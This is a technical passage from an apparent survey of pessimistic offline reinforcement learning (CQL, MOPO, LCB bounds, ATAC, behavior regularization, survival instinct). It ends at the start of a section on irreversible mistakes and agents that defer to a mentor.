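The ordinary loss keeps the values of recorded actions close to their backups. When the critic is a table, minimizing the combined loss lowers each value by α(π/π_D − 1), where π and π_D are the probabilities that the learned policy and the behavior policy give to the action. Suppose the data contain one action 95 percent of the time and another 5 percent, the learned policy chooses each half the time, and α is 0.1. CQL lowers the rare action's value by 0.90 and raises the common one's by about 0.05. It thus overestimates the common action, but the policy's average value falls by about 0.43. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for large enough α, this average is a lower bound on the policy's true value. They also give a stricter version without the second average, which bounds every value from below but underestimates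 more.

CQL's penalty depends on an action's share of the data, while PEVI's depends on how many times the action appears. An action that makes up 5 percent of the data gets the same CQL penalty whether that means 5 records or 50,000, unless the designer lowers α. PEVI's penalty would be a hundred times smaller with 50,000 records than with 5. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that CQL tends to underestimate values too much.

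*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) penalizes uncertainty about what will happen next. It trains several neural networks on the data to predict the next state and reward, then trains a policy in short simulated runs that start from recorded states. Each simulated reward is r − λu, where r is the predicted reward, u estimates the model's error, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized return in the model is a lower bound on its real return. The learned policy's return then falls short of the comparison policy's by at most 2λ times the total u along the comparison policy's simulated path. PEVI's bound has the same form.

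The theoretical λ can be very large. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the most general version of the argument gives λ = 99, so an error of 0.01 in the predicted probabilities leads to a penalty of almost a full step's reward. Yu and colleagues instead choose λ by hand and set u to the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts. They say that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees". It also includes aleatoric uncertainty, so MOPO can penalize an action whose results are noisy but well known. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a version in which u is the disagreement between the networks, which mainly reflects epistemic uncertainty.

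*MOReL* (2020) moves a simulated run to an absorbing state called HALT, with a large negative reward, if the networks' predictions for a state and action differ by more than a threshold. Suppose a shortcut involves two uncertain steps. With a MOPO penalty of 0.3 on each, the policy takes the shortcut if doing so gains more than 0.6 in reward. In MOReL, if the disagreement on either step exceeds the threshold, the run ends there, however much reward the shortcut would have gained.

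### The record since 2020

Kumar and colleagues reported that CQL often earned two to five times the return of earlier offline methods. Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on twelve datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of simulated robots, and compared it with MBPO, the method it builds on, which uses a learned model without the penalty. MOPO scored higher on eleven of the twelve. These are four of the results, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert:

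| Dataset | Imitation of the data | MBPO | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 6.6 | 12.7 | 17.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 35.8 | 9.7 | 63.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 |

The scores varied widely between the six training runs, and MOPO's score of 63.3 had a standard deviation of 38. The last row is the exception among the twelve. Half of that dataset came from a fully trained policy, and copying the data worked far better than either model-based method. The penalty helped most clearly when the task differed from the one in the data. In one test, the data recorded a simulated ant running straight ahead, but the rewards were relabeled to favor running at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO earned 2,531 and MBPO earned 14, while the best recorded run had earned 2,312.

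*Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports the weakness in the last row: MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance even when the dataset contains it. In principle a better choice of λ might help, but an offline learner cannot try out its settings, and choosing without trials is hard. Jiang and Xie show that even when one of two candidate value functions is exactly right, the standard estimation methods cannot be used to identify it without further assumptions.

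Newer methods still use both kinds of model penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trains robot controllers by combining MOPO's penalized reward with PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated runs when they enter unreliable regions, as MOReL does, but without MOReL's large negative reward. The tests have changed more than the penalties. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) runs all its experiments on OGBench, a newer benchmark with a standard set of 50 tasks in ten environments, half involving moving a body and half handling objects. The D4RL scores from 2020 show how much the penalties helped the methods of that time, not how current methods rank.

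## Why the sign changes, and when pessimism is the best offline choice

UCBVI and PEVI do the same calculation, except that UCBVI adds the uncertainty term and PEVI subtracts it. Their guarantees rest on nearly the same argument, but they differ in which actions' uncertainty appears in the bound and in whether the learner can reduce that uncertainty.

### One argument, two bounds

When all the confidence intervals hold, UCB's regret in one round is at most 2r(a), twice the width of the arm a that it picks. The proof does not depend on later rounds, so it also covers a single choice from a fixed dataset. For LCB, with a* again the best arm, the chain of inequalities runs the other way:

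μ(a) ≥ lower end of a ≥ lower end of a* ≥ μ* − 2r(a*)

The loss is then at most 2r(a*), twice the width of the best arm. For a learner that picks the highest plain average, the bound is r(a) + r(a*).

In the three-arm record, A has a width of 0.10 and B a width of 0.50. If A is the best arm, LCB picks it with a bound of 0.20, while UCB picks B with a bound of 1.00, which guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Online, 96 more pulls of B would lower that bound to 0.20. If an offline learner returns "always pull B", the bound stays at 1.00 however long anyone uses the policy. If B is the best arm, LCB's bound is also 1.00.

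The same contrast holds over many steps. Jin and colleagues used the penalty Γ to remove spurious correlation, which left intrinsic uncertainty. If the learner adds Γ as a bonus instead, it never underestimates a Bellman backup and overestimates it by at most 2Γ. Intrinsic uncertainty is then at most 0, and spurious correlation remains:

suboptimality ≤ 2 E_π̂[Σ Γ_h(s_h, a_h)]

The expectation is now over the path of the learned policy π̂ instead of the best policy π*. This is useful online, because the next episode follows π̂ and collects data along that path, which reduces the uncertainty in the bound. Offline, no new data arrives to shrink the bound, and the bonus steers the policy toward actions with a large Γ.

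### The score and the chance to correct mistakes

Differences in scoring alone do not explain why the sign changes, as two other settings show. The commonly cited difference is that researchers judge online learners by cumulative regret and offline learners by the final policy.

In pure exploration, the learner experiments and then returns one policy. Only that policy's suboptimality counts, as in offline learning, yet optimism works well. A learner can run UCB for T rounds, pick one of those rounds at random and return the arm it pulled there. That arm's expected suboptimality is the total regret divided by T, which by the earlier bound is at most about 0.036 with three arms and a million rounds.

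LUCB, a 2012 algorithm for pure exploration, uses both ends of the confidence intervals. In each round it pulls the arm with the highest average, then uses the bonus to choose a second arm, the one with the highest upper end among the rest. The penalty helps it decide when to commit to the leader, which it does once the leader's lower end is above every other arm's upper end, or within a chosen tolerance of it. If A still averages 0.60 and B averages 0.80 after 100 trials each, B's lower end meets A's upper end at 0.70.

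*Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu, 2022) studies the opposite combination, in which the learner is judged by cumulative regret but has no control over its data. In each round, an adversary sets the reward of every action, and the learner and a fixed behavior policy each pick an action. The learner earns the reward of its own action but sees only the reward of the behavior policy's action.

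The learner can estimate an action's reward without bias by dividing each reward it sees by π_B(a), the probability that the behavior policy picks that action. Gabbianelli and colleagues divide by π_B(a) + γ, which pulls the estimate toward zero. With γ = 0.01, close to the value in their simulation, the estimate is on average 2 percent too low for an action that the behavior policy takes half the time and 50 percent too low for one that it takes 1 percent of the time. The learner then uses Exp3, a standard algorithm that gives more probability to actions with higher estimated total reward.

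The regret against an action a over n rounds is of order √(n/π_B(a)), where π_B(a) is the probability that the behavior policy takes a, provided the designer tunes the learning rate to that level of coverage. Without the pessimistic adjustment, the known bound is of order √(n/π_min), where π_min is the probability of the rarest action. Suppose the behavior policy takes the comparison action half the time and the rarest action once in a thousand rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the two bounds are then about 141 and 3,162, ignoring constants and logarithms. In simulations with 100 actions, plain Exp3 did about as badly when the behavior policy favored the comparison action as when it nearly ignored it. The pessimistic version did much better when coverage was good.

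Optimism therefore helps when the learner's choices determine what it sees next and enough rounds remain to use the information. In Gabbianelli and colleagues' setting there are many rounds, but the learner learns nothing about an uncertain action by trying it.

### Pessimism online

A pessimistic agent that controls its own data can fail by never collecting the data it needs. Suppose it knows that one arm always gives a reward of 0.5. A second arm gives 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, but the agent has tried it only once and received 0. With a width of 1/√n, the second arm's interval runs from −1 to 1. UCB would try this arm again because its upper bound is above 0.5, but LCB chooses the known arm because the second arm's lower bound is below 0.5. Like the pessimist in the three-arm example, LCB never tries the better arm again, and it loses an average of 0.4 per round compared with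 always choosing that arm.

In this example, even a reward of 1 on the first trial would not have helped, because it gives a lower end of 0. The second arm would need five rewards of 1 in a row before its lower end passed 0.5, and LCB never tries it that many times. An agent that follows plain averages would abandon the better arm only about one time in nine.

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that such failures are general. In its model, customers arrive one at a time, read all earlier reviews and choose between two products, each of which starts with N reviews. If all the customers are pessimistic to any degree, the gap in quality is at most of order 1/√N, and N is large enough relative to the degree of pessimism, then with probability at least of order 1/√N, no customer ever picks the better product. Expected total regret therefore grows in proportion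 to the number of customers. Customers who simply choose the product with the higher average rating fail with probability of the same order.

Mild optimism is not enough either. If the bonus is √(η/n) for a fixed η, the probability of failure falls exponentially as η grows but never reaches zero. UCB1 avoids this by letting η grow with the logarithm of time. A few optimists can also help the other customers, who read their reviews. If a share q of the customers chooses by the upper end of the confidence interval, the regret bound is almost as good as if all of them did, with an extra term of order η/q.

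### Why the offline rules tie in the worst case

Offline, a bonus brings no later data, so it might seem pointless. Yet Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that optimism does about as well as pessimism by the usual worst-case standard. They consider k arms with a fixed number of observations n of each, and rules that pick the arm with the highest

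average + α/√n.

A negative α gives LCB, a positive α gives UCB, and α = 0 gives the plain average. Let β = √(2 ln(k/δ)), where δ is a small probability of error that Xiao and colleagues set from the counts. For every α between −β and β, the expected suboptimality on any bandit with those counts is at most 12√(ln(k/δ)/n_min), where n_min is the count of the least-sampled arm. No rule can guarantee less than a constant times 1/√n_min, so all the rules with α in this range are equally good in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor.

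They tie because, in the worst case, the arm with the fewest observations can be either the best or the worst. Suppose one arm has four observations with a noise of standard deviation 1, and all the others are known to average 0.5. Four observations are barely enough to tell a true average of 0.4 from one of 0.6. A rule that picks this arm loses reward if its true average is 0.4, and a rule that avoids it loses reward if its true average is 0.6. Sentenac and colleagues find the same limit when only a few online rounds follow the offline data. In their worst case for LCB, the best arm has the fewest observations and every other arm has a fixed reward.

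The rules behave very differently on particular bandits, and Xiao and colleagues derive a separate bound for each rule. The arms are numbered from best to worst, Δ_i is arm i's gap to the best arm, and w_i = β/√n_i is its width. Each bound holds for every i, up to a small extra term δ, so the guarantee comes from the i that makes the bound tightest.

| Rule | Suboptimality is at most | Data it needs |
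|---|---|---|
| LCB | Δ_i + 2w_i | Many observations of one good arm |
| UCB | Δ_i + 2 × the largest width among arms worse than i | Many observations of every arm worse than some good arm |
| Plain average | Δ_i + w_i + the largest width among arms worse than i | Both |

UCB can find the good arm without any data on it, by eliminating the others. If a hospital has tested all the poor drugs thoroughly and the good ones hardly at all, UCB picks a good drug and LCB picks a poor one. But if the hospital has tested only good drugs, UCB picks an untested, poor one.

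The second situation is more common if coverage is random. Xiao and colleagues suppose that m of the k arms, drawn at random, have unlimited data and the others have one observation each. They prove that the bound on LCB's loss is smaller than the bound on UCB's with probability at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. The only exception is when the well-covered arms are exactly the m worst. With two arms, one well covered, each rule has the smaller bound half the time. With ten arms, five well covered, only one of the 252 possible sets favors UCB. The result compares bounds, not actual losses, and assumes that coverage is independent of arm quality. A behavior policy that tends to choose good arms would favor LCB even more.

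Simulations confirmed the pattern for actual losses. Xiao and colleagues used 100 arms whose averages fell from 1 in steps of about 0.01. LCB did best when the best or the tenth-best arm made up 30 percent of the data and the other arms shared the rest equally. UCB did best when the best arm, or all of the top ten, appeared very rarely. With two arms, LCB and UCB each won on half of the bandits. When a random half or quarter of the arms were well covered, the share of bandits on which LCB beat both other rules quickly approached 1 as the number of arms grew.

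### Looking for a criterion that separates them

A stricter standard compares a rule's performance on each bandit with the best that any minimax-optimal rule achieves on that bandit. Online algorithms can meet this standard in the long run, but Xiao and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can, even up to a constant factor.

The proof uses two arms. One rule picks arm 1 unless arm 2's average is higher by more than a small margin. A second rule favors arm 2 by the same margin. Both are minimax optimal up to a constant, and each does extremely well when the arm it favors is better. No single rule can match both, and the ratio by which it falls short grows without limit as the data increase.

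This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the losses can be tiny. In the proof's construction with 100 observations of each arm, the true averages are 1 and 0, and the neutral rule picks the wrong arm in fewer than one in a trillion datasets. A rule that favors the better arm by a margin of 0.1 errs about 200 times less often, which makes no practical difference.

Xiao and colleagues then propose a criterion that does favor pessimism. They divide a rule's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value, measured by the error of a good estimator that already knows which arm is best. For LCB, this ratio is at most a constant times √(ln n), where n is now the total number of observations. For UCB and the plain average, it can be arbitrarily large, even after dividing by √(ln n).

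For example, suppose the best arm has 10,000 observations and a bad arm has one. An estimator can find the best arm's value to within about 0.01, so an algorithm meets the criterion only if its loss is about that small. LCB does so up to the logarithmic factor, while UCB may pick the bad arm. The criterion is close to LCB's own guarantee of 2r(a*), so it isn't independent evidence for pessimism. Xiao and colleagues present it as a characterization of when pessimism is the right choice, which is when the main goal is to do well on data that cover the best arm.

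### Holding the best arm's coverage fixed

Jin and colleagues called pessimism minimax optimal, and Xiao and colleagues saw their results as a challenge to that claim. Both sets of theorems are correct, because they define the worst case differently. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of observations of each arm and take the worst case over which arm is best, which includes bandits whose best arm has few observations. Jin and colleagues measure the loss relative to the uncertainty along the best policy's path, so such a bandit counts as hard for every algorithm.

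Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, directly set a minimum for how well the data cover the best policy. In a bandit, their coefficient C* means that the best arm's share of the data is at least 1/C*. The worst case is taken over everything else, so the best arm can no longer be arbitrarily rare in the data, but there can still be bad arms with one lucky observation.

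Under this criterion, choosing the arm with the highest average reward fails badly. Suppose a dataset has 460 records of an arm that always pays 0.5, and one record each of 40 arms that pay 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. At least one of the 40 records will show a reward of 1, except with a probability of about one in 100,000. Choosing by average then picks an arm with such a record and loses 0.25 in expected reward, although the best arm makes up 92 percent of the data. UCB makes the same mistake. LCB, with the penalty that Rashidinejad and colleagues use, gives those arms a negative lower bound and picks the best arm.

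With N records, LCB's expected suboptimality is provably at most of order √(C*/N), up to a logarithmic factor. When C* is at least 2, no rule can guarantee a better order. If the best arm supplies a tenth of 10,000 records, C* is 10 and the bound is about 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms.

When C* is below 2, the best arm makes up more than half of the data, and the learner does better with a simpler rule that ignores the rewards and returns the arm that appears most often. If the best arm's share is 80 percent and there are 100 records, this rule's expected loss is at most about 2 in 10 billion, while LCB's bound is about 0.11, ignoring logarithmic factors. But the rule can fail completely if the best arm has less than half of the data.

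LCB picks the most-played arm when the penalty is enormous, and the arm with the highest average reward when there is no penalty. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the penalty gives the best rate both above and below C* = 2, so LCB is not fully optimal in bandits even under a criterion that suits it.

With two or more states and one decision in each (a contextual bandit), this weakness disappears. LCB's suboptimality is of order √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N for S states, up to logarithmic factors, and no rule can do better for any value of C*. Choosing the most-played action is no longer safe, because the poor choices can be concentrated in one state. With C* = 1.5, up to a third of the records may show the same bad action in a single rare state, where they outnumber the records of the best action. With ten states and 10,000 records, LCB's bound rises from 0.001 for purely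 expert data (C* = 1) to about 0.03 at C* = 2. LCB can be used without knowing in advance which kind of data was collected. For full decision processes, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove nearly the same result and conjecture that LCB is optimal for all values of C*.

Gabbianelli and colleagues later found the same division in their own setting, where Xiao and colleagues' lower bound also holds. Plain Exp3 therefore has the best worst-case rate, and the pessimistic adjustment improves only the guarantees against well-covered policies. Gabbianelli and colleagues say their results do not settle whether pessimism is the best way to handle such data.

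### A learner with a prior

Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, go further and argue that LCB is unsuitable for their objective. Their learner starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the arms' values, and updates it with the one dataset it has to get a posterior. The objective is to find a policy whose regret is small with high posterior probability.

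A correct prior already removes much of the problem the penalty is meant to solve. Suppose the prior for each arm has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise also has standard deviation 1. A single reward of 1 then gives an estimate of 0.5, whereas 100 rewards with an average of 1 give 0.99. The prior already lowers the estimate for the arm with one reward, which may have been luck, so a further penalty can lower it too much.

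Petrik and colleagues construct a case where this happens. One arm's value is known to be exactly 0. The others have posterior means β standard deviations above 0, where β is the multiplier in LCB's penalty. Every arm's lower bound is then 0, so LCB chooses the first arm if it breaks the tie in that arm's favor. With ten arms and a 10 percent error tolerance, an earlier LCB method called FlatOPO uses a β of about 10.7, so it would reject arms that are almost certainly better than the first.

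Petrik and colleagues' own algorithm, BRMOB, minimizes an upper bound on the regret and may randomize between arms. If two arms look equally good, an even split halves the loss from having chosen the wrong one. In simulations BRMOB had the lowest regret overall, and choosing the arm with the highest posterior mean also beat LCB by a wide margin. They found no value of β at which LCB did better than the posterior mean. But they measured regret under the posterior itself, so the results do not show what happens when the prior is wrong.

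Petrik and colleagues still recommend LCB when the goal is instead to maximize the reward that the learner can count on with high probability. For that goal, an arm known to be worth 0.5 is better than one that is equally likely to be worth 0.3 or 0.9, even though the second arm has a higher mean and choosing the first risks a regret of 0.4.

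## Pessimism as deference to the policy that collected the data

A pessimistic offline learner's penalty is smallest for the actions that the behavior policy took most often, so its choices tend to follow that policy, even though it never queries an expert.

Suppose a hospital has records of two drugs. Doctors gave drug A to 100 patients, with an average reward of 0.50, and drug B to 25 patients, with an average of 0.70. An LCB learner subtracts c/√n from each average, where n is the number of patients. With c = 1, the results are 0.40 for A and 0.50 for B, so it picks B. With c = 3, they are 0.20 and 0.10, so it picks A, the doctors' usual choice. The two drugs tie at c = 2. Whatever the averages, a large enough c makes the learner pick the drug with more records.

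This is close to imitation, or behavior cloning, which ignores rewards and copies the recorded actions. But an imitator would give A to 80 percent of patients and B to 20 percent, while the heavily penalized learner would always give A. In problems with many steps, a learner such as PEVI also avoids common actions that lead to states with few records.

Only the differences between policies' penalties affect which policy is chosen. In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) point out that subtracting the same large constant from every policy's value does not change the choice.

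### Penalties on uncertainty and penalties on distance

Buckman and colleagues divide pessimistic offline algorithms into two families. Uncertainty-aware algorithms, such as MOPO and MOReL, penalize an action according to how little the data reveal about its outcome. Proximal algorithms, among which they count CQL, penalize the distance between the new policy and the behavior policy. In each state, their proximal penalty is

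α × TV/(1 − γ)²,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the share of probability that the new policy moves from some actions to others. The discount factor is γ, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty.

The distance penalty is cruder because, like CQL's penalty, it does not shrink as data accumulate. If the hospital's records grow a hundredfold, with the same averages and proportions, the LCB learner picks B for any c below 20. But always giving B still moves 80 percent of the probability, so its distance penalty stays the same. A proximal algorithm may therefore miss the best policy even with infinite data.

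Buckman and colleagues show that a proximal penalty is an uncertainty penalty that treats every action as completely unknown. It assigns each action an uncertainty of 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible total reward, however often the action appears in the data. Any real measure of uncertainty gives a tighter penalty.

With γ = 0.99, moving a share x of the probability can raise the total reward by at most 100x, while the penalty for doing so is 10,000αx. Once α reaches 0.01, the penalty is at least as large as any possible gain, so the algorithm imitates the policy that collected the data. The proof that the penalty prevents overestimates uses α = 1, a hundred times that value. Practical versions use a weaker penalty, which lets them do more than imitate but loses the guarantee against overestimates.

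Experiments in an 8-by-8 gridworld matched the theory. As the dataset grew from one transition to 200,000, the uncertainty-aware algorithm approached the best policy, while the proximal one improved on imitation but did not reach the best policy. On four small video games, Buckman and colleagues tested only the proximal kind, because they knew of no sound way to compute uncertainty for a neural network. The proximal algorithm copied near-optimal players well and improved somewhat on more random ones. In the game Freeway, however, it barely beat imitation, even though a learner with no penalty played almost perfectly after training on moderately random data.

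They expected better uncertainty estimates to make proximal methods obsolete, but *Potential-Guided Flow Matching for Vision-Language-Action Policy Improvement* (2026) still presents a distance penalty as a standard way to improve a policy offline.

### A two-action example

That standard objective, known as behavior regularization, chooses the policy π that maximizes

average Q under π − τ × KL(π ‖ π_β),

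where Q is the estimated value of each action, π_β is the behavior policy and τ sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a measure of distance between probability distributions. It is the average under π of ln(π/π_β).

Suppose the behavior policy takes a common action 90 percent of the time and a rare one 10 percent. Their estimated values are 0.50 and 0.80. If the new policy takes the rare action with probability p, the objective is

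0.50 + 0.30p − τ[p ln(p/0.1) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.9)].

Setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = (1/9) × e^(0.30/τ).

The rare action's new odds are its old odds, 1 to 9, multiplied by a factor that depends on its advantage in value. In general, the solution gives each action a probability proportional to π_β × e^(Q/τ).

| τ | Probability of the rare action | Expected reward if the estimates are right |
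|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

As τ grows, the policy approaches the behavior policy's 90–10 split, so in the limit it imitates that policy exactly. This caution helps if the estimate of 0.80 was too high by chance. If the rare action is really worth 0.20, a learner that always takes it loses 0.30 per decision compared with always taking the common action, while the policy with τ = 1 loses 0.04.

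If the estimates are right, though, the policy with τ = 0.1 loses 0.09 per decision compared with always taking the rare action, and more data will not help unless the designer lowers τ. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a KL penalty always leaves the policy short of the best one if the behavior policy sometimes takes worse actions. The penalty also rules out any action that the reference policy never takes, because the usual convention, which *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) follows, makes the divergence infinite if π takes one.

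### Doing no worse than the data

A distance penalty discourages good and bad departures from current practice alike. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead maximize the lowest plausible gain over the behavior policy. They call this relative pessimism, as opposed to absolute pessimism, which maximizes the lowest plausible value. The two can disagree when the value of the behavior policy is itself uncertain. Suppose two possible worlds fit the data:

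| Policy | Reward in world 1 | Reward in world 2 | Lowest reward | Lowest gain over behavior policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior policy | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Steady policy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Adjusted behavior policy | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Absolute pessimism picks the steady policy, which earns half as much as current practice in world 2, while relative pessimism picks the adjusted policy, which beats current practice in both worlds.

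Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, ATAC, sets an actor against a critic. For each policy π that the actor considers, the critic picks the value function f that minimizes

average of [f(s, π) − f(s, a)] + β × (Bellman error of f).

The average runs over the recorded states s and actions a, and f(s, π) is the average value of the actions that π would take in s. The first term is therefore the apparent advantage of π over the recorded actions, which the critic tries to minimize. The Bellman error measures how badly f fits the recorded rewards and transitions, and β sets the weight of this error. The actor chooses the policy with the highest apparent advantage under the f that the critic chooses in response to that policy.

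The resulting policy is no worse than the behavior policy if the true value function of π is among the critic's candidates. That function has no Bellman error, and its first term equals the true gain of π over the behavior policy, multiplied by 1 − γ. The critic's minimum cannot be higher than this, so it never overestimates the gain. For the behavior policy itself, the first term is zero for every candidate, because f(s, π) and f(s, a) have the same average. The actor can therefore always get zero by imitating the behavior policy, so the policy it chooses has a true gain of at least zero.

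This argument works for every β ≥ 0, as long as the behavior policy is among those the actor can choose. With a finite dataset, the guarantee holds up to an error that shrinks as the data grow, if β grows more slowly than the number of records and the actor's optimization succeeds.

At β = 0 the critic ignores the recorded rewards. It can then fit a value function that makes any departure from the behavior policy look harmful, so the actor learns to imitate that policy. Cheng and colleagues therefore call imitation the most pessimistic kind of offline learning. They suggest starting from β = 0 and raising it until performance drops. This requires some trials in the real environment, but none should use a policy much worse than current practice.

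On D4RL's medium-expert data for HalfCheetah, ATAC scored 94.8, the behavior policy 64.3, and a version of ATAC with absolute pessimism 39.7. On the matching Hopper data, the scores were 111.9, 64.7 and 46.5, in the same order. Cheng and colleagues used online trials to choose β for both versions, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

ATAC did much worse on human demonstrations. In a task with a simulated hand and a pen, the demonstrators scored 207.8 and ATAC scored 53.1. None of the other offline methods matched the demonstrators either. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the demonstrators' choices depended on more than the current state. If so, no policy available to the actor could copy them, and the guarantee would not apply.

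### Good behavior from wrong rewards

The pull toward the data can be so strong that the rewards hardly matter. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the negatives of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents, using five offline algorithms. These are some of the scores, measured by the true reward:

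| Dataset and algorithm | Behavior policy | True rewards | Zeros | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium (ATAC) | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay (ATAC) | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert (ATAC) | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Walker2d, medium (CQL) | 62.0 | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |

In the first row, the agents trained on each wrong reward scored about twice as high as the behavior policy, and higher than the agent trained on the true reward. The agents trained on wrong rewards kept the one-legged robot upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps in an episode. On average, the behavior policy lasted 457 steps and an imitator lasted 541.

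Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with a bias in the data. A recorded run of the hopper ends when it falls, so the data contain nothing about what comes after. A pessimistic learner gives unrecorded futures a very low value and therefore prefers actions that keep it among recorded states for as long as possible. Li and colleagues call this the survival instinct. Negating the rewards penalizes the agent for each good step, but the agent still expects a larger penalty for leaving the data. An imitator does not look ahead in this way, so it also copies the actions that came just before a fall.

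The medium dataset is biased in that its longer runs also earned more reward, so an agent that stays within the data for long does the task well. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximizes whatever reward it is given, subject to never leaving the data. It can therefore do well if the reward is right, or if the policies that stay within the data are good anyway. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) notes that PEVI's penalty depends only on which states and actions are in the dataset, not on their reward labels. Wrong labels therefore do not weaken the pull toward the data.

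The other rows show what happens without a helpful bias. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so staying within the data does not favor fast runs over slow ones. Agents trained there with wrong rewards did worse than the behavior policy. The medium-replay data come from many policies, so the agent can survive in several ways and needs the true reward to find the best one. CQL failed almost completely on Walker2d, so a method may not be pessimistic enough in practice to produce the effect.

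The wrong-reward agents did get some help from the true reward. For each dataset and type of reward, Li and colleagues tested up to four strengths of pessimism and kept the one with the best score under the true reward. They also removed the transitions in which the robot fell. Removing them does not explain the hopper result, since ATAC with true rewards and the same removal scored 88.1.

In another test, they deleted all unsafe transitions from a set of safety tasks and trained ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the remaining data. These algorithms performed comparably to specialized safe-learning methods, but on some tasks the agents incurred about six times the permitted cost.

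These findings complicate the usual advice to collect the most varied data possible. Variety raises the best performance an agent can reach with the right reward, but it also makes the agent more dependent on that reward. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found both effects in scheduling jobs on machines. Random schedules were better training data than narrower sets of good ones, but the advantage shrank or reversed when the reward no longer matched the goal or the recorded schedules were incomplete.

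The findings also cast doubt on benchmark scores, because an algorithm may score well without learning much from the rewards. Li and colleagues recommend also training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards for comparison. Because of this problem, *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which tests ways of learning rewards from human preferences, collected new datasets instead of relying on D4RL.

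### How a dataset differs from a mentor

Buckman and colleagues liken the offline learner's problem to that of an agent with a mentor. Both must decide when to trust their own estimates and when to copy someone else. But a mentor can respond to a situation nobody has met before, while a dataset contains no action to copy there. In Buckman and colleagues' gridworld, the imitator acted at random in states without records. A neural network would extrapolate an action from other states, whether or not the doctors or drivers who generated the data would have chosen it. Pessimism steers the agent away from such states, but chance or a change in the environment can still take it there.

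Deference also preserves faults in the data. If doctors rarely gave older patients an effective drug, a pessimistic learner will tend to withhold it too, because the records contain few such cases. Li and colleagues warn that offline learning can reproduce social biases in this way, and that relabeling the data with a different reward does not easily correct them. A mentor may share the doctors' bias, but someone can at least ask the mentor about the drug directly.

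Finally, the offline learner never asks about what it is uncertain of. In the hospital example with c = 3, it chooses drug A, and nobody finds out that B had the higher average and was rejected only because it had fewer records. An agent with a mentor could respond to the same uncertainty by asking about B before deciding.

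## Irreversible mistakes and agents that defer to a mentor

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One brings high reward forever and the other low reward forever, whatever the agent does afterwards. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, trace the example to a 2005 book by Hutter.

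No learner can guarantee high reward here without outside knowledge. Suppose the good action gives a reward of 1 on every later step, the bad one gives 0, and the learner picks the first action with probability p. Over T steps it expects to lose pT if the first action is the bad one and (1 − p)T if the second is. At least one of these losses is T/2 or more, so over a million steps every learner expects to lose at least 500,000 in one of the two worlds. Neither optimism nor pessimism helps, because both actions have the same highest plausible value and the same lowest one. A single observation would show the learner which action is bad, but it can get that observation only by making the irreversible choice.

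Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. UCBVI does this by assuming restarts, and UCRL2 by assuming communicating processes. Other researchers give the agent prior knowledge, such as a list of the catastrophic actions, and a few let it query a mentor. Another approach relaxes the standard by comparing the agent only with the best policy from its current position. Under that standard, an agent permanently trapped by an earlier mistake can still count as performing perfectly, because no policy could do better from there.

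### Why thorough exploration leads into traps

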